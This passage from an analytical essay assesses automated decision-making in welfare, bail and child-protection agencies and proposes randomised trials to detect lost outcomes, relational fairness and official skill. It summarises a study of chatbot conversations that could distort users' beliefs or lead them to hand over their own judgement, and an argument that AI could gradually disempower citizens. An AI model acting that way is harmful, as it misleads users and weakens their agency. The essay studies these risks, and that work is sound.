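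Loss of skill is also harder to measure in officials than in doctors, because no test can confirm that a claimant had a "good reason" in the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. An agency's records might therefore show no sign that its officials were slowly getting worse at recognising good reasons. The officials might even agree with each other more if they all got worse together.

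One study of judges comes closer to the question, although it concerns rules rather than software. Sentencing guidelines were binding on US federal judges for almost two decades, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that judges who had worked under the binding guidelines kept closer to them afterwards than judges appointed later. The earlier judges may have formed a lasting habit of not deciding for themselves, but they may also have come to think the guidelines were good, or the later judges may have differed for other reasons. Keeping closer to the guidelines also doesn't show that a judge has become worse at sentencing. Yang found that differences between judges doubled after the change, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would count as a drawback of restoring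 discretion.

### Deferring to the software

Officials can keep their skills but fail to use them because they rely too much on software, a tendency called automation bias. This leads to two kinds of mistake. An official may act on a wrong recommendation, for example by suspending a claimant who should not have been suspended. He may also fail to act because the software gave no warning, for example by not phoning a woman who was left off his list. Agencies are less likely to discover the missed call, because a woman who doesn't know that anyone could have phoned her won't complain.

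People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance, while having to answer to others reduces it.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested public officials in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. People in the second experiment also followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whoever gave the advice.

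The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who didn't favour the algorithm either. Unlike the earlier participants, they showed no sign of following advice selectively to fit a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare-benefits affair, then still recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results count against the idea that officials trust algorithms more than human experts. They don't show that officials check advice properly, because officials who accepted mistakes from both sources would produce the same results. Participants also made only one decision each, about an invented case, whereas an official who has seen the software get a thousand files right may check the next one less carefully than someone new to it.

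Training may help people keep to their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and found that the cadets changed their answers less often after receiving advice. It suggested the cadets' training as a possible reason, but did not test this. Changing answers less often is an improvement only if the advice was wrong.

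### Recommendations as protection from blame

Officials may also follow software because it protects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies this using a change in Kentucky's bail law. Kentucky already had a checklist that rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high, and court staff could tell the judge the rating by telephone. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The ratings did not change, so the recommendation gave judges almost no new information about the defendant.

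If judges cared only about information, the recommendation should have changed their decisions very little. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants.

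The law also required judges to consider the rating, which had been optional, and this may explain part of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. About 16% of defendants at the cut-off had been released without money bail, so this means roughly 5 or 6 more in every 100.

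Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame. In an invented example, a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of offending if released, and she would suffer 4 units of blame if he did, so releasing him carries an expected burden of 0.8 units. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which would trouble her by 1 unit, so its expected burden is 0.5 units, and she demands money bail. Now suppose the state recommends release, and she can tell angry voters that she followed the recommendation. If that cuts the blame to 2 units, the expected burden of releasing him falls to 0.4 units, and she lets him go even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

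Albright's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because she did not measure blame. Judges may instead have thought they ought to respect the legislature's clearly stated wishes. Saving effort is a less likely reason, since a judge could override the recommendation with a couple of words, such as "flight risk".

It is also unclear whether the judges became less responsible. Some may have been demanding money from defendants they thought safe because they feared bad headlines, and the recommendation may have let them do what they already thought right. But a recommendation can also protect officials from blame for harsh decisions. A caseworker who follows a recommendation to suspend a claimant's payments can blame the software if she turns out to have been in hospital, but if he keeps paying her and she is a fraudster, he has to explain why he ignored it.

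### Reviewers who are human in name only

Lack of time, like fear of blame, can lead a person to sign every decision without really making any. A caseworker with ninety recommendations to review in an hour has 40 seconds for each. If the software is right 98% of the time, he can approve everything unread and be right just as often, so his manager may have no reason to suspect him. A thorough colleague would be slower and would usually reach the same answers.

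de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined a Dutch city's tool for deciding who is eligible for welfare. The tool applies rules that software developers have derived from the law, and the city's public register of algorithms stresses that a caseworker has the final say. The researchers worked with eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. One of them pointed out that the register reveals nothing about the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, for instance, or have to justify each disagreement in a report that quality-control staff then check. The study did not observe caseworkers, so these are only possibilities. But the city did not track the tool's errors either. Its own assessment described them as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without that number,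 nobody can say whether the caseworkers catch the errors.

To review a decision properly, an official needs time to open the file, access to facts beyond those the software used, the power to change the result, and no penalty for changing it. He also needs to be able to decide the case himself. Deferring to the software and losing skill may reinforce each other, because an official who never disagrees with it gets little practice at deciding, and then has more reason to distrust his own judgement. Allegheny County's call workers spotted many wrong scores, but many of these workers had learned to read the records before the software existed.

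### A state that needs fewer people

A more ambitious argument concerns the relationship between citizens and the whole state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over governments, economies and culture without any AI system seizing power. Their argument about states goes as follows:

1. States serve their people partly because they need them, as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials.
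2. This gives people leverage besides their votes. Citizens can protest or stop cooperating, and officials, police officers and soldiers can refuse orders.
3. AI could eventually produce much of a country's wealth and do much of the state's work, including policing and the interpretation of laws.
4. A government would then lose less by neglecting its citizens, and would have fewer officials who could refuse.
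5. Elections might continue, but citizens would find it harder to understand or influence what the state does.
6. States that refused to automate might fall behind their rivals, so each has a reason to carry on.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Studies of wrongful suspensions would therefore miss citizens' loss of influence over the rules, because decisions could become more accurate at the same time.

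The point about refusal has some historical support. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But officials can refuse good orders too. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry. Most officials comply, and Robodebt carried on for years despite criticism from staff inside the department. Human staff seem an unreliable safeguard against ordinary bad policy, though they may matter more in the rare case where a government turns on its own people.

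### Oil as a comparison

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxes. They argue that such governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. If so, countries that find oil should become less democratic, or at least become democratic more slowly.

The evidence on whether oil wealth weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-rich countries may have differed from others before anyone found the oil. Their paper *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. In *The Big Oil Change*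 (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries and started to keep most of the profits. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

Oil money seems more likely to help an existing autocracy survive than to destroy an established democracy, which is somewhat reassuring for countries such as New Zealand and Britain. But the comparison with oil may understate the danger from AI, because oil money can replace taxes but not officials. Kuwait's government employs most of the country's working citizens, and it still needs people to run its ministries and police its streets. A state that used AI for both revenue and administration would not need its people for either, and no such state has ever existed.

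Pensioners are a counterexample. Most of them no longer work and few could threaten a government by force, yet democracies spend heavily on them, probably in large part because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whom the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to retire one day, and that elections themselves may depend on those people's leverage. Nobody can test either explanation yet. Automating the yearly review of a benefit removes only a tiny part of that leverage, so evidence from benefit offices can't settle whether elections would still protect people if most of it were gone.

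### Disempowerment in conversations with chatbots

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied individuals rather than states. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. The ratings covered whether a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged.

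The most common kind of severe case, in which the chatbot might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among separate conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who gave ratings may also have changed. Users rated these moderate or severe cases more favourably than average.

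This is only indirect evidence about government. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what somebody did next. The users were private individuals, many of whom might otherwise have asked a friend and copied the friend's words. The data also cannot show whether citizens have less influence over the state. Sharma and colleagues do suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces either group. If work done with AI reflects people's values less well, important work could drift away from those values while humans still appear to be doing it. A small example would be a caseworker who asks a chatbot whether a claimant sounds honest, then pastes the answer into the claimant's file. The favourable ratings also suggest that the caseworker might be satisfied with the tool.

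### Skills worth giving up

People have given up many skills without regret. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which GPS has largely replaced. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. By that test, a caseworker loses something important if they can no longer tell whether a claimant is confused or dishonest, but not if they can no longer calculate a benefit by hand.

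Others see a change in skills rather than a loss. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the endoscopy study, argue that doctors who no longer have to search every frame can pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it with what happened after calculators and autopilot. Budzyń and colleagues' reply cites evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying, which makes autopilot a less reassuring example. The letter allows for this risk by proposing that hospitals schedule regular work with the software off and measure separately how well doctors do with and without it.

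Automated tools can also improve people's skills. In Okumura's study, the better doctors improved at working unaided, and child-protection teams in Colorado seem to have thought harder about a family's present situation once they had a score summarising its past. Software could show a caseworker which of last month's suspended claimants had been in hospital. Many offices have never provided this feedback, and he might learn more from a year of it than he had in ten years without it.

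Losing a skill matters more when people are unlikely to notice that the technology replacing it has failed. A driver whose GPS is wrong soon finds herself on the wrong street, but a caseworker who approves a wrongful suspension may never hear about it, especially if the claimant is too ill to complain. An agency therefore needs some people who can still decide a case from scratch, but perhaps not many. It could keep a small team for appeals and have its members decide a sample of ordinary claims each month without seeing the system's recommendation.

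Claimants could also lose skills. If decisions are made by software and claimants never have to explain why a form was late, they may get worse at explaining themselves. Susienka's worry that citizens stop feeling responsible for the decisions made in their name would apply to them too. But many claimants were never good at explaining themselves to officials, and those who were had an unfair advantage. A woman who struggles to write letters can now use a chatbot to help her explain that she was in hospital, which gives her a better chance of keeping her home even if she learns nothing about writing letters.

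## How to design a test that could show a loss

An agency that wants to know whether automation causes a loss should decide in advance which results would suggest that it doesn't. Otherwise supporters and critics can both cite the same figures as proof. The table lists a proposed test for each kind of loss.

| Kind of loss | What to measure | Groups to compare | Result that would count against a loss |
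|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Wrongful refusals, hardship, appeals and their success, people who drop out | Claimants assigned at random to an official, an official with software, or software alone | Software alone does no worse than a limit set in advance, including for ill and disabled people |
| Relational | Whether people feel heard, and how much delay or error they accept for a hearing | Claimants with equally clear cases who know whether a person or software decided | People feel equally heard, and few who have experienced both would wait for an official |
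| Capacity | Scores on cases decided without software, and the share of planted errors that officials catch | Officials who use the software and similar officials who don't, over several years | Both groups do equally well, including their new recruits |

### Three groups of claimants

The proposed test for outcome loss is a trial with three groups. In the first group, an official decides each claim alone. In the second, an official decides with a recommendation from software, and in the third, software decides alone. A computer assigns each new claim to a group at random, so that the people in the three groups are alike on average.

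The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which accompanies HM Treasury's general evaluation manual, *The Magenta Book*, tells evaluators to consider experiments first. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* calls a randomised trial the most robust method. An agency that can't assign individual claims at random could introduce the software office by office, in random order.

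All three arms need the same rules, including any exception for a "good reason", and the same phone waiting times. Indiana changed its rules, its caseworkers and its phone service together, so nobody could separate their effects. Automation also frees officials' time. The agency could use those hours to staff a phone line that serves all three arms, and study staff cuts separately. The UK government guidance says evaluators should document exactly what the existing service involves. An office that spends 40 seconds on a file and one that spends 20 minutes would both count as "official alone", although automation would replace a very different service in each.

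The third arm, in which software decides alone, may be impossible. In the Colorado child-protection trial, Grimon and Mills ruled it out on legal and practical grounds. However, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to learn something about software alone without letting it decide. The study randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score and recommendation before setting bail.

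To illustrate their method with invented numbers, suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it, and releases 800 defendants in each group. Without the score, 160 of those released offend and 640 don't. With it, 140 offend and 660 don't. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who offends, or detaining someone who wouldn't have. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who wouldn't offend if released. The judge released 20 more of these people with the score, so he must have needlessly detained about 20 fewer. He also released 20 fewer people who offended. He therefore made about 40 fewer mistakes with the score, although the total number of mistakes in each group is still unknown.

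The method gives only a range for how the software would do alone, because the software would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. In Dane County, the range was narrow enough to show that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations alone did worse than the judge. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so other judges might do worse.

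### Counting the people who lose out

An agency can count rejections more easily than it can find out which were wrong. The UK government guidance illustrates this with an invented grant scheme. Officers with fraud-detection software reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups, and the guidance concludes that the software hasn't led officers to reject more legitimate applications.

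A trial should count wrongful refusals per 1,000 applicants, not per 1,000 refusals, because a system that refuses more people can wrongly refuse more of them even if appeals overturn the same share of its decisions. If software refused 2,000 applicants and officials refused 1,000 from a group of the same size, and appeals overturned 4% of refusals in each group, 80 applicants would win their appeals in the software group and 40 in the other.

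Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, as Michigan's reversal of about 44,000 unchallenged fraud penalties suggests. A footnote in the guidance proposes that people outside both groups re-check decisions. The United States already assesses refusals in food assistance, and the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17% of decisions to deny, end or suspend this benefit in the 2023 fiscal year were inaccurate.

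The headline error rate that year was much higher, 44.5%, because it also counts late or unclear notices and other procedural faults. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a similar national figure for 2024, with state rates ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia. A trial should report wrong decisions and faulty notices separately. Otherwise, a program that only makes letters clearer might appear to make better decisions.

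Reviewers should count wrongful approvals too, because an arm that approved everyone would have no wrongful refusals. They could also compare the arms at equal refusal rates, as researchers compared bail judges with an algorithm at equal release rates.

To measure hardship, an agency needs records that its own decisions don't create, such as rent arrears, evictions and hospital admissions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The children may well have been safer, but reports could also have fallen because children in foster care no longer lived with the families that neighbours might have reported. Hospital records like those in the Colorado trial would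 therefore be stronger evidence.

The agency also has to follow everyone assigned to each arm, including people who give up. Suppose 1,000 people start a claim in each arm. Officials finish 950 claims and wrongly refuse 19 people, or 2%. Software finishes 800 and wrongly refuses 8, or 1%, but 150 more people drop out of its arm. If even a tenth of those 150 were entitled to the benefit, that is 15 people, which is more than the 11 wrongful refusals the software avoided. More entitled people would then go without the benefit under the software than under the officials.

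The same principle applies to officials who ignore the tool. In Colorado, teams with access to the score looked at it in at least 73% of decisions. Leaving out the rest could bias the result, because teams may have skipped the score when a case looked easy.

### When most overrides are wrong

Even a perfect count of right and wrong decisions can mislead, because some decisions matter much more than others. Suppose officials override the software 100 times. In 90 cases the software was right, and each override reduces welfare by 1 unit, perhaps through a small overpayment. In the other 10, the override prevents something like an eviction and raises welfare by 20 units. Total welfare rises by 110 units (10 × 20 − 90 × 1), even though most of the overrides were wrong. The officials would do more good than harm as long as each correct override gained more than 9 units.

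Officials' overrides can also reduce welfare overall even when most of them are right. If 90 overrides each raise welfare by 1 unit and 10 each lower it by 20, welfare falls by 110 units.

A trial needs to record how much harm each error did. Reviewers could grade errors without knowing which arm of the trial they came from, using a scale that might cover days without income and whether the person lost her home. The agency would publish the scale before the trial, because if it decided how much each harm counts after seeing the results, it could make almost any arm look best.

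In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that access to the score helped protect children from the worst 1% of harm, as measured by their index of hospital visits. More than half of the children with hospital-confirmed maltreatment were in that 1%.

### Saving an override for later

Officials may also have to ration their overrides because managers tolerate only a few or beds are limited. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official with a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods.

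In each period, two households need the same place in housing. The standing rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The official can override the rule if the other household would benefit more. The gain from overriding it, Δ, is how much more that household would benefit, or zero if the worse-off household would benefit more.

The official should override only if Δ is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. With τ periods left, including the current one, and k overrides left, this value is V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1). The first term is the total welfare she can expect from the periods after this one if she keeps the override, and the second is the total if she uses it.

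The simplest case has two days and one override. On the second day she has no reason to save the override, so she uses it for any gain at all. Saving it on the first day is therefore worth the average gain on the second day, counting a day with nothing to gain as zero, and that average is the threshold a first-day gain must exceed for her to use the override.

As an invented example of the rule, suppose that half of all days offer a gain, and that these gains average 10 units. Her threshold is then 5. If the gains always lie between 8 and 12, she should take any gain on the first day. Suppose instead that 90% of gains are worth 2 units and 10% are worth 82. The average and her threshold are unchanged, but she should now pass up a gain of 2 and save her override in the hope of a larger gain tomorrow. She therefore uses it on the first day only 5% of the time, compared with 50% in the first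 case.

An official with a limited number of overrides has more reason to wait when large gains are rare. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of gains, only the distribution's shape affects how often she overrides. Doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting, so her choices stay the same. In their simulation with 20 periods and five overrides, an official who faces rare, very large gains saves most of her overrides for the end, while one whose gains are more alike uses them at a nearly constant rate.

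So an official who rarely overrides may still be adding a lot. She may be waiting for the few cases that matter most, and a three-month trial might end before one arrives. But the model can't show that real officials improve anything, because it assumes that they see the gain before deciding and that the gain is never negative, which rules out harmful overrides like the 90 in the earlier example. It also counts only total welfare, so taking a place from the worse-off household is an improvement whenever the other household would benefit more, which many people would dispute.

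Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They relied on professional judgement, so there was no formal recommendation to override. The researchers therefore trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about a household, and counted every departure from its prediction as an override.

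Caseworkers' overrides varied with the available space. When more households had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to override the tree's choice of transitional housing and send a household to a shelter. About four extra departures in the previous week were associated with 19% lower odds of such an override. Overrides were also more common on Mondays and in October, when the US federal financial year starts.

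These patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing their discretion, but also with the simpler explanation that they fill whatever beds are free. As the researchers acknowledge, the Monday peak could come from weekend staffing, or from different kinds of cases waiting until Monday. The records also show only when caseworkers departed from their usual practice, not whether any household was better off as a result, or by how much.

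### How many cases a trial needs

A trial has to be very large to detect rare but grave errors, such as leaving a seriously ill person without an income. Suppose officials make such an error in 1 case per 1,000 and software in 2. The usual formula for the number of cases in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (its statistical power). The trial therefore needs about 23,500 cases in each arm, or 70,500 for all three. Even then, the comparison between officials and software would depend on roughly 24 grave errors in one arm and 47 in the other.

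The Colorado trial had fewer than 5,000 children, so it would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting this doubling. It could detect a difference in injury admissions because those are far more common.

Assigning whole offices to an arm requires even more cases, because claims handled in the same office tend to turn out alike. If each office contributes 500 cases and 0.1% of the variation in errors lies between offices, the number needed rises by half, to about 35,000 per arm.

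A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that software is safe. To provide good evidence against a loss, a trial has to rule out any increase in grave errors above a limit the agency set beforehand. If the limit is one extra grave error per 1,000 cases and software is exactly as safe as officials, the trial would need about 15,700 cases per arm to have the same 80% chance of ruling out an increase of that size.

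National benefits agencies handle enough claims for such a test, but re-checking them all would be expensive. One proposal is for an official and the software to decide the same 50,000 claims separately, with only one of the two decisions taking effect. If they disagree on 4% of the claims, reviewers need to examine only 2,000 files. When the only choice is to pay or refuse, the official and the software are either both right or both wrong on the claims they agree on, so those claims can't affect which of them makes more errors. Researchers could also use the paired decisions to test whether officials can tell apart claims that look identical in the data. This method can't measure hardship or dropping out, because those depend on what happens to people.

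### Asking people whether they were heard

An agency could look for relational loss by asking people soon after a real decision whether they felt heard. American courts already have a standard survey for this, the National Center for State Courts' *Access and Fairness* (2022). A similar questionnaire, Isabella County's *Public Access Fairness Survey*, asks whether the judge "listened to my side of the story" before deciding. In the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Court User Survey Report* (2022), 72.4% of court users agreed that the judge had done so.

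Comparisons and large samples both seem feasible. The National Center for State Courts worked with Ohio's Supreme Court to compare ratings of remote and in-person proceedings. *2023 District Court Access and Fairness Survey Results* (2024), from the Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office, draws on nearly 15,000 responses.

Benefits agencies can ask similar questions. In Social Security Scotland's *Client Satisfaction Survey 2024-2025 Summary Report* (2025), 79% of respondents believed that the agency had treated them with dignity, and 76% with fairness. The survey also includes the statement "staff listened to me", but according to the Scottish Government's *Devolved disability benefits*, this went only to people who had been in contact with staff. In a trial, that would leave out most of the automated arm, so the agency would need a statement that everyone could respond to, such as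 "My circumstances were considered before the decision."

People who lose their claims are usually less satisfied, so a difference between arms might reflect the results rather than the treatment. The agency could limit the comparison to clear cases, where a reviewer and the software agree on the answer before the computer assigns the claim to an arm. Nearly everyone would then get the same result in either arm. The agency would then tell claimants truthfully who had decided.

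Testing for relational loss may need a separate trial, because participants have to know whether a score was used. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that defendants don't know whether the judge saw one, because knowing might change how they behave.

The agency could also find out what people would give up for a hearing. In survey experiments such as Horvath and colleagues' study of permit systems, participants make only imaginary choices. The agency could instead offer each claimant a real choice between a decision by software today and a hearing with an official after a randomly assigned wait. Suppose 60% choose the hearing when the wait is one week, 45% when it is two weeks and 20% when it is four. The longest wait the typical claimant would accept is then between one and two weeks.

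The agency would have to pay the benefit while people waited for an official. Otherwise people without savings would choose software because they couldn't afford to wait, and the trial would mostly measure who had savings. The agency should also ask people why they chose as they did, since some may want an official because they expect leniency.

Error is harder to study this way, because no agency should make extra mistakes on purpose. But once the main trial has measured how often officials and the software make mistakes, the agency could tell claimants the results and let them choose who decides their claim. If officials wrongly refuse 5 people in 100 and the software wrongly refuses 3, a claimant who still chooses an official accepts a slightly higher risk of being wrongly refused. To study larger differences, the agency would have to ask claimants what they would choose in hypothetical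 cases.

The best people to ask are claimants who have experienced both procedures. If the agency assigned claimants to a new arm at each yearly review, many would have experienced both within a few years. Their preferences would be less likely to come from resignation, like Anna's, or from having dealt only with officials.

### Testing skill without the software

Measuring capacity loss takes longer. One proposal is to have officials decide a set of test cases, perhaps 40 files twice a year, without the software. Experienced reviewers would agree on the answers beforehand. The files would preferably be old cases in which later events showed whether the claimant had a good reason. The first round has to happen before the agency starts using the software. After that, the agency would compare the results of officials who use the software with those of similar officials who don't. The Polish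 endoscopy study had no such comparison group.

Some of the files should be incomplete, and a tester should be ready to answer the phone as the claimant or her sister. Otherwise the test would measure how well officials read a file, but not whether they still think to phone someone about what is missing.

The agency should report results for new recruits separately. Experienced officials might keep their skills for decades while recruits never acquire them, so the average score could stay high until those officials retired.

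Planted errors could reveal whether officials have stopped using a skill they still have. The agency would occasionally replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one, record whether the official noticed, and stop any wrong decision before it reached the claimant. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Allegheny County's software fault was an accidental version of this test, but an agency running the test deliberately could choose the cases at random. The errors need to be rare, because officials who find one in every twenty files will check more carefully than usual. The agency should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when.

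The two tests can distinguish explanations that the endoscopy study couldn't. An official who does well on the test cases but misses planted errors has probably kept his skill but stopped paying attention, so more time for each file might help. One who does badly on both is more likely to need retraining.

Planting errors also requires far fewer cases than waiting for real mistakes. By the same formula, a test needs about 290 planted errors in each group to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share caught, or somewhat more if each official receives several.

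An agency could test whether citizens lose capacity by asking people in each arm of the test why their claims were refused and what evidence might change the decision. For both officials and citizens, the comparison only works if some offices continue without the software for years, because once every official has used it, there is no comparison group.

### What no trial can settle

Suppose a trial finds that, for every 1,000 claims, software makes 3 fewer wrongful refusals than officials, but 220 fewer people feel heard. After five years, officials who use software catch 70% of planted errors instead of 80%. These results don't show whether automation is a net gain without a way to weigh the three kinds of loss against each other.

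Researchers can still work out what each side must believe. Leaving the planted errors aside, someone who prefers officials must think that making about 73 people (220 ÷ 3) feel heard matters more than sparing one person a wrongful refusal. That view may seem absurd if the refusal leads to an eviction, but reasonable if the agency corrects it within a week.

Claimants' choices are useful evidence of how much risk a hearing is worth, but they can't settle the question. Each claimant weighs only her own risk against her own hearing. A government has to decide for people who want different things, and for future claimants who will depend on skills that today's officials may be losing.

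A trial also cannot settle whether a relational loss counts if nobody feels it. Even if people in all three arms felt equally heard, and nobody was willing to wait a day for an official, Susienka could still argue that the state owed some of them a decision by a person.

A trial could at least show how much recognition there was to lose. The agency could record how long officials spend on each file, whether they contact the claimant and whether they have the power to change the result.
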